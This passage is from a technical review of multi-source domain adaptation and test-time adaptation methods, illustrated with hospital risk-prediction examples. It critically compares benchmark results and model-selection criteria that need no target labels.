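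The correction worked because the two groups were well separated and most first labels were right. On the test domain of Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour gives the correct label 10% of the time, and training on its predictions teaches the network to rely on colour even more. Confidence rises in both cases, so a rise doesn't show whether the adaptation worked. A better check is to adapt each source hospital's model separately and compare the results. If the adapted models label many patients differently, at least some of them are wrong, although agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

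Methods of this kind often add an information-maximisation term, which rewards confident predictions for each record and a variety of labels overall. Variety is greatest when all labels are equally common, so the term is poorly suited to an outcome that affects 4% of patients. The nearest-centroid rule assigns exactly one label per record, so it can't handle a patient with two diseases or, in the paper's example, an aerial image that shows both buildings and trees.

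Self-supervised training uses the unlabelled target data without predicting labels for it. While the network learns the real task on the sources, it also learns an artificial task whose answers come from the target records, such as filling in a hidden part of an image. This approach relies on features useful for the artificial task also helping with the real one. Filling in a radiograph mostly requires knowing the shape of ribs and lungs, so the learned features may not capture a small lesion. If the loss on the artificial task keeps falling while accuracy on held-out source labels drops, the two tasks are competing.

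### Hedging between the sources

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine pseudo-labels with worst-case training. They learn features Φ from all the source data and fit a separate classifier p_k for each source. A target record's pseudo-label is a mixture of these classifiers' predictions, with weights β_k. The final model f minimises the loss under the least favourable weights and small changes to the features:

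$$\min_f\;\max_{\lVert\beta-\bar\beta\rVert\le\varepsilon_2}\;\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{\lVert v-\Phi(X)\rVert\le\varepsilon_1}\ell\Big(f(v),\;\sum_k\beta_k\,p_k(\cdot\mid X)\Big)\right]$$

Here β̄ gives the sources equal weight. The setting ε₂ limits how far the weights can move, and ε₁ allows for a target sample that is too small to represent the population.

Suppose three source classifiers give one patient risks of 10%, 20% and 60%. If the weights could take any values and this were the only patient, the prediction with the smallest worst-case cross-entropy would be 50%. With risks of 10%, 15% and 20%, it would be 20%. The method therefore gives cautious predictions where the sources disagree and predictions close to theirs where they agree. It assumes that the target's labelling rule is a mixture of the sources' rules, with the same weights for every patient. Unlabelled records can't confirm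 this assumption, but wide disagreement between the source classifiers shows that it matters.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on tasks with misleading cues: land and water birds on the wrong background (Waterbirds), hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and coloured digits. The table shows accuracy on the target.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
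| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| ATDOC (pseudo-labels) | 47.3% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without them | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |

On CelebA, all nine adaptation methods that used no group labels did worse than no adaptation. But the test's design exaggerates both their failure and the new method's success. Each target was a single minority group, such as blond men, so it apparently contained only one label, and a model that predicted "blond" for everyone in that group would score 100%. Matching the features of such a target to those of a source with both labels must cause errors, so the result illustrates the label-frequency problem more than the effect of misleading cues. On Colored MNIST, none of these methods came close to producing a useful model.

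The new method also did well on digits, where the target contained all ten classes. When built on STAR, an existing adaptation method, it scored 91.3% on the move from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits with only ten unlabelled images per class. STAR alone scored 66.8% and source-only training 59.6%. When tuned without target labels, the new method still scored 85.1%. But every experiment had only one real source, which the researchers resampled to make ten, so the method's benefit with several real hospitals is untested.

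### Separating causes from effects

Ng and colleagues try to allow for every kind of shift at once by dividing the hidden factors behind the data into three groups: causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. If the label is lung cancer, smoking is a cause, a cough is an effect, and asthma is another cause of the cough. Covariate shift is the special case where only the causes change, and label shift is the case where only the label's frequency changes.

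The label-shift calculation shows why this division helps. Suppose 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it have a certain symptom. If 26% of smokers in the target have the symptom, their risk is 20%. If 14% of non-smokers have it, theirs is 5%. The unlabelled records thus reveal the risk for each cause separately, even if it differs from the risk in the sources. Ng and colleagues also let the symptom's frequency among the sick and the healthy change, provided that a few numbers describe the change and that enough sources are available to learn its pattern. For a target τ, they combine the two parts by Bayes' rule:

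$$P^\tau(Y=k\mid X)\;\propto\;P^\tau(\text{effects}\mid Y=k,\ \text{other causes})\;P^\tau(Y=k\mid \text{causes})$$

GAMA learns the hidden factors with variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few variables and reconstruct it from them. The table compares its average accuracy with that of other methods. The most accurate of these, iMSDA, also separates hidden factors, but less finely.

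| Method | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the sources only | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| DANN | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| M3SDA | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| iMSDA | 76.2% | 93.5% |
| GAMA | 77.3% | 93.7% |

GAMA scores 8.5 points higher than source-only training on Office-Home and 17.1 points higher on PACS, but it beats iMSDA by only 1.1 and 0.2 points. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper, so the difference from iMSDA on PACS is too small to count as an improvement. On Office-Home, removing the parts of GAMA that model how the label relates to its causes and effects lowered the score to 76.0%, slightly below iMSDA, so those parts appear to account for the lead.

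The theory doesn't explain these scores. It guarantees that the method can recover the three groups only if there are at least 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different domains, where n is the number of hidden factors and m is the number of direct links between them. Five factors with six links would require 17 domains. Office-Home and PACS each have four, including the target, which is enough for only one hidden factor. Five source hospitals and a sixth as the target would be enough for only two.

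## Adapting only at the moment of prediction

The methods above train a new model for each target population. A company that supplies two hundred hospitals can't easily train a model for each, and some hospitals won't share their records outside the hospital. The company can instead train a single model on the source hospitals, as in DG, and let its predictions depend on unlabelled records from the hospital using it, or on a description of that hospital.

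### Comparing hospitals as well as patients

Blanchard and colleagues later named their original DG method marginal transfer learning. It predicts by comparing a new input with every training input. A common choice for its kernel, the product of input similarity and domain similarity described earlier, is

$$K\big((P,x),(P',x')\big)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mu_P-\mu_{P'}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)k(x,x')$$

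where μ_P is the mean map of all the patients in a hospital, as in DICA. Unlabelled records are enough to estimate the distance between two mean maps. The prediction for patient x in a hospital with covariate distribution P is

$$f(P,x)=\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,K\big((P_i,x_{ij}),(P,x)\big)$$

Training chooses a coefficient a_ij for each source record, to minimise the average loss plus a penalty on complexity.

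Suppose two source records have the same features as a new patient. The record from hospital A has the outcome and a coefficient of +1, and the one from hospital B does not have the outcome and has a coefficient of −1. If the new hospital's similarity is 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, the two records add 0.8 to the score, in favour of the outcome. With the similarities reversed, they add −0.8. In a pooled kernel model, they would cancel out in both cases. The method can therefore handle posterior drift, but only if hospitals with similar patients also tend to label them similarly. Large datasets need an approximation, because 50,000 source records have 2.5 billion pairwise similarities.

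### Practising adaptation during training

Marvin Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a network to adapt by making it practise on the sources. Each training step of adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) has four parts:

1. Pick one source hospital and draw a batch of K records from it.
2. Adapt the model with the batch's covariates only.
3. Measure the adapted model's loss on the batch's labels.
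4. Update both the original model and the adaptation rule to reduce that loss.

In symbols, ARM minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hospital}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\ldots,x_K;\phi)$$

where g is the prediction model, θ its weights, and h the adaptation rule with its own weights φ. One version of h passes each record through a small network, averages the results and gives the average to the prediction model as an extra input, much like a learned mean map. Another recomputes the means and variances in the network's normalisation layers from the batch. A third takes a gradient step on a learned loss that needs no labels.

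Normalising by the batch average can remove a laboratory's offset, but it can also cause errors when the proportion of sick patients changes. The earlier blood measurement averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If a new laboratory's readings are 1.5 higher and half the patients are sick, subtracting the batch average puts healthy patients at about −2 and sick ones at about 2. A cut-off of 0 then works, whatever the laboratory's offset. But if only 10% of the batch are sick, healthy patients average −0.4, and the same cut-off misclassifies 21% of them. If nobody is sick, it misclassifies half the patients. Normalisation is useless for a batch of one patient, because subtracting the average always gives 0.

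Such batches are common in medicine. If an outcome affects 4% of patients, 27% of random batches of 32 patients contain nobody with it. ARM can learn to allow for this if the training batches have the same mix, but it will still adapt wrongly when a ward sends its sickest patients first.

### Updating a finished model

Test-time adaptation changes a model that had no special training for it. Dequan Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021) proposed a widely used version in *Tent*. It normalises with the statistics of each target batch, and adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers to lower the average entropy of the predictions,

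$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all labels are equally likely. The hope is that more confident predictions will also be more accurate.

A model that gives every patient the same label with certainty also has zero entropy, and repeated updates can produce such a model. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that these methods can fail when batches are small, have unbalanced labels or mix several kinds of shift. They traced much of the instability to batch normalisation. Networks that normalise each record separately were more stable, but some still collapsed to a single label.

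Entropy minimisation is also poorly suited to risk prediction, because it makes a well-calibrated model worse. If a patient's true risk is 10%, the correct prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats, but an incorrect prediction of 0% has an entropy of zero.

### Weighting the source models by likeness

A developer can also train one classifier per source and combine them differently for each new input. Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2018), in *Best Sources Forward*, train a network with N such classifiers f_j and an extra branch that estimates the probability w_j(x) that an image comes from source j. The combined output is

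$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j(x)\,f_j(x)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j(x)$$

where α sets how far the weights move back towards equality. The method needs only the one image, so the size and mix of a batch don't matter.

It scored 70.3% on PACS, compared with 67.1% for pooled ERM with the same network. On digits rotated by six different angles, it averaged 92.0%, compared with 89.1% for the best earlier method. Most of that gain came from the 45° target, for which the sources include nearby angles. But the same digits appear at every angle, which is the leak described earlier.

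The weighting contributed little on PACS. In a test without fine-tuning, accuracy averaged over the four styles was 65.3% with equal weights (α = 1), 65.7% with the estimated weights alone (α = 0) and 66.1% with a blend of the two (α = 0.25). Mancini and colleagues report that the estimated weights alone did best on average, but the blend's average is higher in their own results. The weights also add up to 1 even for an image unlike any of the sources, so they don't indicate when every classifier is unsuitable.

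### Merging hospital models during deployment

*The Mean is the Mirage* (Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to clinics that share models but not data. Each clinic fine-tunes the same pretrained image network on its own records. At a new clinic, the method merges the fine-tuned networks' weights into one network for each batch of 32 unlabelled images, without gradient steps.

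Simple averaging of weights worked for networks trained on the same pooled data but is less reliable here. If two sets of weights have equal length and lie at an angle ϑ to each other, their average has cos(ϑ/2) times the original length, or half at 120°. The angles were largest in the classification layer, which each clinic trains from scratch.

The method therefore weights the models by their confidence. If E_k is the average entropy of model k's predictions on the batch, model k's encoder (everything before the classification layer) gets a weight proportional to 1/E_k. For three models with entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the encoder weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. The classification layers get separate weights. To set these, the method selects the model that best combines low entropy with stable predictions when the images are slightly altered, and favours models whose entropy is close to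 that model's. Finally, the method smooths the weights over successive batches.

Ambekar and colleagues compared merging the separate models with averaging their predictions, on five medical datasets. They used two versions of the same network, which differ in the size of the patches they divide each image into. The merged model was more accurate in all ten comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points and about 1.1 on average. Only the dataset of retinal photographs has clinical centres as its domains. On that dataset, the merged model was 2.6 points more accurate with one version of the network, reaching 52.3%, and 1.2 points more accurate with the other, reaching 55.7%. In the other datasets, the domains are types of tumour, scan directions or image artefacts such as hair. The main comparisons don't include pooled ERM, so they support merging only where clinics can't pool their records.

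The method still worked with unbalanced batches, scoring 87.3% on PACS when about 29 of every 32 images came from one class. It probably avoids the failures of entropy minimisation because it only chooses among existing models and doesn't normalise using batch statistics.

Weighting models by confidence is still risky when outcome rates differ, and Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on entropy is a limitation under severe shifts. If two models had learned only their own hospitals' pneumonia rates, 1% and 34%, their entropies would be 0.056 and 0.64. The first model would then get 92% of the encoder weight at any new hospital, including one where a third of the patients have pneumonia.

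### Telling the model about the domain

Domain-informed ERM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, minimises the same average loss as pooled ERM, but the model also takes a domain marker as input. For text, they add the marker to the prompt. For images, they join an embedding of the style's description to the image features and train a linear classifier on both.

| Task | Marker | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
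|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment as judged by individual annotators | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv2 features | Short description of the style | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, large CLIP features | Short description of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The pattern fits their theory that a marker helps to the extent that it changes the best prediction. Annotators gave conflicting labels to the same sentence about 40% of the time, so knowing who the annotator is should help a lot. Reviewers differ less in how they convert opinions into star ratings, and their writing style is only a weak sign of those differences. On PACS, where one classifier suits every style, the marker can help only a model that is too simple.

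The PACS results only roughly match that last prediction. A medium-sized DINOv3 model gained 2.7 points, more than the small one (1.6), and the whole gain came from photographs. The classifier also cannot have learned in general how a description relates to the labels, because each training set contained only three descriptions.

The Amazon experiment does test on new domains, since it trains on 1,252 reviewers and tests on 1,334 others. The gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the variation between the baseline's runs (±1.1). But accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile also rose, from 55.1% to 56.4%, and simpler classifiers on frozen features gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points in four comparisons. A small benefit is therefore likely. A learned average of the reviewer's texts, the neural counterpart of marginal transfer learning, did no better than a plain average.

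### Were the annotators new?

The jump to 90.5% was almost certainly measured on annotators who were also in the training data. It would be the best evidence for this approach if they were new to the model. Zhu and colleagues report 59,235 training examples and 1,419 test examples, and call only the Amazon reviewers "unseen". Hugging Face's *TID-8* dataset card lists two versions of the same sentiment data. The version with exactly those sizes has the same annotators in training and test, while the version that separates them has 42,439 training and 18,215 test examples.

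A test annotator's profile would then also appear in training, attached to about 40 of that person's labels. The profile has twelve attributes, including age, income, region and politics. Even if each attribute had only three equally common and independent values, there would be 531,441 possible profiles for 1,481 annotators, so a profile nearly identifies the person.

In these data, an annotator's identity is very informative about their labels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *You Are What You Annotate* that predicting each annotator's most common label, regardless of the sentence, was right 49.5% of the time. This matches the accuracy of pooled ERM, which is given the sentence but not the annotator's identity. Adding learned embeddings of each annotator and their past labels to the model raised accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% for annotators in the training data, but lowered it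 from 43.9% to 37.9% for new ones.

This does not directly test demographic profiles, because a model can read a new annotator's profile, whereas a new annotator's embedding is untrained. Profiles may well help with new people, but probably much less than with familiar ones. For a different task, the *iNews* (2025) dataset card on Hugging Face reports that profiles explain 15.2% of the variance in people's emotional reactions to news, and improve accuracy by up to 7% for a model with no training on the task. The 90.5% applies to annotators whose habits the model has already learned. Zhu and colleagues do not report the same experiment on the version with separate annotators, which would show how much carries over to new people.

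### What a developer needs

Most of these methods need a batch of target records, which should represent the hospital's patients. For marginal transfer learning, or a version of ARM that summarises the batch, the hospital can supply last year's unlabelled records once and keep using them, so that a patient's prediction doesn't depend on who else was admitted that day. A hospital without such records has to rely on metadata, which every site must record in the same way. For example, "teaching hospital" is a poor marker if it means a university centre in one country and any hospital with trainees in another.

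The number of source domains is a harder constraint. A model given twelve facts about each of five hospitals can use them to identify the hospital, just as an annotator's profile identifies the annotator, and what it learns that way won't help at a sixth hospital. With so few sources, it is safer to choose one marker in advance, such as the share of surgical patients, and add it to a simple model.

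The developer should then compare that model with pooled ERM in a leave-one-hospital-out test, using batches of the size and mix expected in practice. The test is also worth repeating with each held-out hospital's marker swapped for another hospital's. If the scores don't fall, the marker isn't helping, and any improvement over pooled ERM has another cause.

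## Choosing an adapted model without target labels, and what adaptation has gained

An adaptation method produces many candidate models. With DANN, for example, the developer must choose the penalty strength λ and when to stop training, and a bad choice of either can make the model worse than one trained without adaptation. A developer who tries nine methods with three values of λ, and saves each run at 50 points, has 1,350 candidates and no target labels to test them with.

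Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report that most papers on adaptation use target labels to choose the models with the highest accuracy on the target, so the published scores are higher than a developer without those labels could expect. The practice continues in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), which includes a test comparing its own models, chosen without target labels, with rival models chosen with them. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that approximate physics simulations, argues that researchers should evaluate each adaptation method together with its rule for choosing a model.

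### Criteria that need no target labels

The simplest criterion is accuracy on held-out source data. It tends to favour models that have adapted little, because adaptation often lowers source accuracy. When Musgrave and colleagues used it to choose among DANN models on DomainNet, they almost always ended up with the unadapted model that training had started from.

Importance-weighted validation estimates the target error by averaging the losses on held-out source records, using the same weights as importance-weighted training. On average, this estimate equals the target error if P(Y | X) is the same in both domains and the sources include every kind of target patient, but a single estimate can be far off. If severe patients make up 1% of the source and 50% of the target, each has a weight of 50. About ten of 1,000 validation records will then come from severe patients, and each error on one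 of those raises the estimated target error by five percentage points.

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed deep embedded validation (DEV) to make the estimate more stable. DEV computes the weights from the network's features, where source and target usually overlap more than in the raw inputs. It also uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If W is the weight and L the weighted loss, the estimate is

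$$\bar L-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}\,(\bar W-1)$$

Suppose the model errs on 30% of severe and 10% of mild patients, so its true target error is 20%. If the validation sample happens to contain 14 severe patients instead of ten, the average weight is 1.2 and the plain estimate is about 26%. The correction brings the estimate back to 20%. However, Musgrave and colleagues found that DEV's scores can approach infinity, for example when the weights hardly vary, and they rescale the weights in a version called DEV-N.

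You et al. describe the estimate as unbiased, but this holds only if the probability of the label given the *features* is the same in source and target. A bad adaptation can break this condition. In the earlier case of swapped labels, where adaptation matches sick target patients to healthy source patients and healthy to sick, every weight is 1. The estimated target error therefore equals the source error, even though every target prediction is wrong.

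Other criteria use only the predictions on target records. One is to choose the model with the lowest prediction entropy, which Tent minimises, on the assumption that confident models are accurate. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial example where this assumption fails. DANN aligned a target cluster with the wrong source class. Because the adapted model was confident, it scored better on entropy than the unadapted model, although most of its predictions were wrong.

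Their alternative, soft neighbourhood density (SND), assumes that target records with similar outputs share a label, and that good adaptation draws such records closer together. Let s_ij be the similarity between the model's outputs for target records i and j. SND turns each record's similarities into probabilities and averages their entropy over all n records:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},\qquad \mathrm{SND}=-\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

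With τ = 0.05, distant records get almost no probability. A record with many near-identical neighbours has high entropy, so a higher SND should mean a better model.

Musgrave and colleagues proposed a third score, the nuclear norm of a table of predictions with a row for each record and a column for each label. This norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is high when the predictions are both confident and varied. The table below compares the three scores for 1,000 target patients, half of them sick.

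| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | SND (higher is better) | Nuclear norm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prediction right and certain | 100% | 0 | 6.21 | 44.7 |
| "Healthy" for everyone, with certainty | 50% | 0 | 6.91 | 31.6 |
| Every prediction wrong and certain | 0% | 0 | 6.21 | 44.7 |

Entropy is the same for the collapsed model in the second row and the perfect one, and SND ranks the collapsed model higher because all its outputs are neighbours. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise checking that the model still fits the source data. That check catches a model that has collapsed everywhere, but not one that is accurate on the source and gives every target patient the same label. The nuclear norm penalises collapse, but it assumes that the labels are about equally common. If only 4% of patients are sick, a perfect model scores 37.3,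 while a model that calls half of all patients sick scores 44.7. None of the three scores can detect the swapped labels in the last row, because swapping labels doesn't change the scores.

Circular validation adapts a model to the target and predicts the target's labels. It then adapts a second model from the target back to the source, treating those predictions as true, and measures how many of the real source labels the second model recovers. A collapsed model, which gives every target example the same label, does badly because the second model can't learn to separate two classes from one label. But a model that swaps the two classes may pass, since a second swap on the way back would undo the first. The method also doubles the training.

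Finally, a developer can look for agreement between models. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, a study from July, do this in three steps:

1. Within each adaptation method, let each of 13 criteria nominate its best model.
2. Average the nominated models' predicted probabilities for every target record, and take the most likely label as the reference.
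3. Choose the single candidate that agrees best with the reference, averaging the agreement over the labels.

With two labels, a candidate that has collapsed to predicting one label scores only 50%, provided the reference contains both. The method assumes that different models make different mistakes, which is unlikely if the target hospital has its own admission rule.

### What the choice costs

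Musgrave and colleagues tested such criteria on a million saved models from ten adaptation methods. The table shows average accuracy over 12 transfers between DomainNet's styles for DANN and minimum class confusion (MCC). MCC trains the network to make less ambiguous predictions on target records.

| Method | No adaptation | Chosen with target labels | Chosen without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 50.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% |
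| MCC | 50.3% | 61.6% | 60.9% |

DANN lost its whole gain, while MCC kept almost all of its gain. MCC was paired with ClassAMI, a criterion that measures how well the predicted labels match clusters in the network's features. With ClassAMI, MCC beat the unadapted model in all 12 DomainNet transfers and all 12 Office-Home transfers. On a transfer from plain to coloured handwritten digits, however, it scored 49.9%, below the unadapted model's 57.6%. The researchers paired each method with its criterion after seeing how well the criterion's scores tracked target accuracy, so a developer with a new problem might have chosen a worse pair.

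The best criterion can change even between similar tasks. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) measures regret, which is the accuracy lost by not choosing the best available model. For models trained on DomainNet's photographs and used on clip art, regret was 0.3 with entropy, 4.5 with source accuracy and 49.3 with DEV. When the target was sketches, regret was 3.1 with entropy, 0.5 with source accuracy and 4.6 with DEV, so source accuracy did better than entropy.

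### Images, text, brain signals and tables

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested adaptation on a wider range of data, covering 51 shifts in eight real datasets. Pretrained networks first converted most of the images and text into covariates. The benchmark then applied 20 adaptation methods, none of which trains a neural network. An inner loop of cross-validation chose the settings without target labels, and an outer loop measured accuracy on fresh target records.

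The table compares three of the methods. CORAL here transforms the source covariates so that their covariances match the target's, instead of adding a penalty to a network. The other two are versions of optimal transport, which moves the source records onto the target's distribution while moving them as little as possible overall. The linear version applies one linear transformation to all the source records, while the class-based version moves records individually and uses their labels to guide the matching.

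| Data | No adaptation | CORAL | Linear transport | Class-based transport | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (images) | 65% | 65% | 66% | – | 89% |
| Office-Home (images) | 56% | 57% | 57% | 53% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 62% | 64% | 62% | 96% |
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 73% | 82% | 97% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 70% | 70% | 68% | 73% |
| Mushrooms (table) | 72% | 72% | 76% | 82% | 100% |
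| Phishing sites (table) | 91% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 97% |
| Brain signals | 55% | 62% | 61% | 52% | 64% |

Linear transport had the best average rank of the 20 methods and never fell below the unadapted model in these averages. Its gains were large on three datasets and small or absent on the rest. Class-based transport did better on newsgroups and mushrooms but worse than no adaptation on four datasets. Seven of the 20 methods had a worse average rank than no adaptation. Reweighting methods mostly made little difference, perhaps because the sources did not cover the target.

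On artificial data, whether adaptation helped depended on the kind of shift. One form of optimal transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the distribution of X within each class changed, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when only the label frequencies changed, because it moved records of one class onto the other to make the totals match.

Across datasets and methods, target accuracy correlated at 0.71 with circular validation, 0.56 with importance-weighted validation, and at most 0.06 with entropy, SND and DEV. These figures combine easy and hard datasets, so they partly measure how well a criterion separates easy datasets from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between models for one target. Some methods lost up to 10% accuracy when models were chosen without target labels. The table's results are still slightly optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues chose for each method the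 criterion that gave the highest average target accuracy on these same datasets.

Networks trained to adapt had similar problems. On Office-Home, MCC raised accuracy from 58% to 66%, but DANN reached only 59%. On brain signals, DANN lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%.

### Medical images

The July study by Xiong and colleagues covers seven transfers between datasets of brain scans or chest radiographs. The models had to recognise Alzheimer's disease or pneumonia. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for sick and healthy patients.

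| Way of choosing the model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 90.8% |
| Agreement, with nominations within each method | 84.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all the models | 83.0% |
| DEV-N, the best single criterion | 81.5% |
| Loss on source data | 80.7% |

The agreement method beat every individual criterion on five of the seven transfers. Averaging all the models, without any nominations, was enough to produce half of its three-point lead over DEV-N.

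The gap to the first row probably overstates what better selection could gain. Each brain-scan test set has only about 100 people, so a model's measured accuracy can easily be three points too high or too low. Picking the highest of 1,350 scores on the same people favours models that scored well by chance.

In August, the same group (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) published *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, a larger study that trained more than 80,000 models for 11 transfers, including two between different kinds of eye scan. Models chosen with all the target labels averaged 84.5%. Those chosen by the best criterion in each transfer averaged 78.2%, but a developer could not identify that criterion in advance. Averaging the predictions of the nominated models, instead of choosing one, gave 78.0%. This beat the best criterion in eight of the 11 transfers, but in one other it scored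 55.1% against 74.9%, which cancelled those gains. Labelling up to 25 brain scans, or 5% of the target validation records in the other datasets, gave 79.5%.

A fair comparison uses the same rule to choose the adapted and unadapted models, because the unadapted model's score also depends on when its training stops. On one transfer between brain-scan datasets, the unadapted model scored 88.2% when target labels determined the stopping point, higher than the 85.7% of the adapted model selected with DEV-N. When DEV-N determined the stopping point too, the unadapted model scored 80.9%, and eight of nine adaptation methods beat it. With another criterion, only five of the nine did.

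These studies mostly adapt from one source at a time. A developer with labelled data from five hospitals can instead choose the method and settings by leave-one-domain-out selection, which holds out each hospital in turn and uses its covariates for adaptation and its labels only for scoring. This can reveal collapse and swapped labels, but it takes five times as much training.

### Real shifts with unlabelled target data

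In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. The result, WILDS 2.0, is the main test of adaptation on naturally occurring shifts. They tuned every method, including pooled ERM, on labelled data from validation domains separate from both the sources and the target. On six of the datasets, the methods could train on unlabelled data from the target domains.

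Besides DANN and CORAL, they tested methods that train on predicted labels and methods that learn from unlabelled data before the main training. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" on the sources, uses it to label the target records, and trains a "student" on heavily altered images with those labels. SwAV groups unlabelled images into clusters and trains the network to put altered versions of an image in the same cluster. The network then learns the main task from the labelled sources.

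| Task and measure | Pooled ERM | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellite images, worst-region accuracy | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation × 100 | 49 | 36 | 33 | 42 | 45 |
| Finding wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5 | – | – | 49.3 | – |
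| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
| Review ratings, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | – | – |

Unlabelled target data clearly helped on two of the six tasks. On the other four, no method beat pooled ERM. On the two remaining datasets, animal photographs and toxic comments, the unlabelled data came from other domains, and no method clearly improved on pooled ERM.

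The tumour result, on Camelyon17, is the benchmark's strongest evidence for adaptation, though it covers only one target hospital. SwAV gained 9.4 points, and its runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for pooled ERM. However, random changes to the training images, including their colour, had already raised pooled ERM from 70.8% to 82.0% without any target images. The study also didn't try SwAV on unlabelled slides from other hospitals, so the gain may come partly from training on more tissue rather than on this hospital's tissue.

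On land use, a model trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images scored 58.7% in the worst region. Using those labels raised the score by 23.9 points, while Noisy Student gained 3.0 points without them, about an eighth as much.

The successful methods depend on altering an image without changing its label. Nobody has equally good alterations for molecules or text, and cropping a photograph of wheat can remove the objects the model has to find. This limitation isn't visible on familiar benchmarks such as DomainNet, where every method in the study except CORAL beat pooled ERM on the shift from photographs to sketches.

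WILDS 2.0 did not test methods that model each source separately, such as MDAN and M3SDA, so it does not show whether MSDA methods work. It merged the sources, and DANN, for instance, learned to match the combined source data to the target. Methods that model each source separately could do better where the sources differ greatly from one another, and Sagawa and colleagues name them as a direction for future work.

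### Better networks and smaller gains

*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) found that adaptation improves accuracy less with better networks. For DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method raised accuracy by 20% relative to no adaptation with a ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin, a newer transformer of similar size. Swin without adaptation scored 55.5%, compared with 54.5% for the best published adaptation method using a ResNet-50.

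Kalluri and colleagues also found that removing three quarters of the unlabelled target images lowered accuracy by only about 1%. For a hospital, this suggests that a modest number of unlabelled records may be enough, and that waiting for more is unlikely to fix a method that doesn't work. They used each method's published settings instead of retuning it for each network, so unsuitable settings may partly explain the smaller gains with newer networks.

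Their comparison also exposed a problem with published baselines. When they switched off adaptation in the original code of several methods, the source-only models should have been equally accurate, but their scores differed considerably. The code differed in details unrelated to adaptation, such as classifier depth or augmentation strength.

### Adaptation against domain generalisation

Few studies compare DG and MSDA methods on the same data with equal tuning. The two fields share datasets such as Office-Home and PACS, but their papers usually compare methods only within one field. Ng and colleagues (2026) tested their adaptation method on both datasets against source-only training and other adaptation methods. *PAPT++* (2026) also includes Office-Home in its tests and compares its DG method with other DG methods.

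Combining their tables would not give a fair comparison, because the baselines on PACS differ by 7 to 9 points before any adaptation. Training on the sources alone scores 76.6% in the table by Ng and colleagues, while pooled ERM scores between 83.8% and 85.5% in the DG tables discussed earlier.

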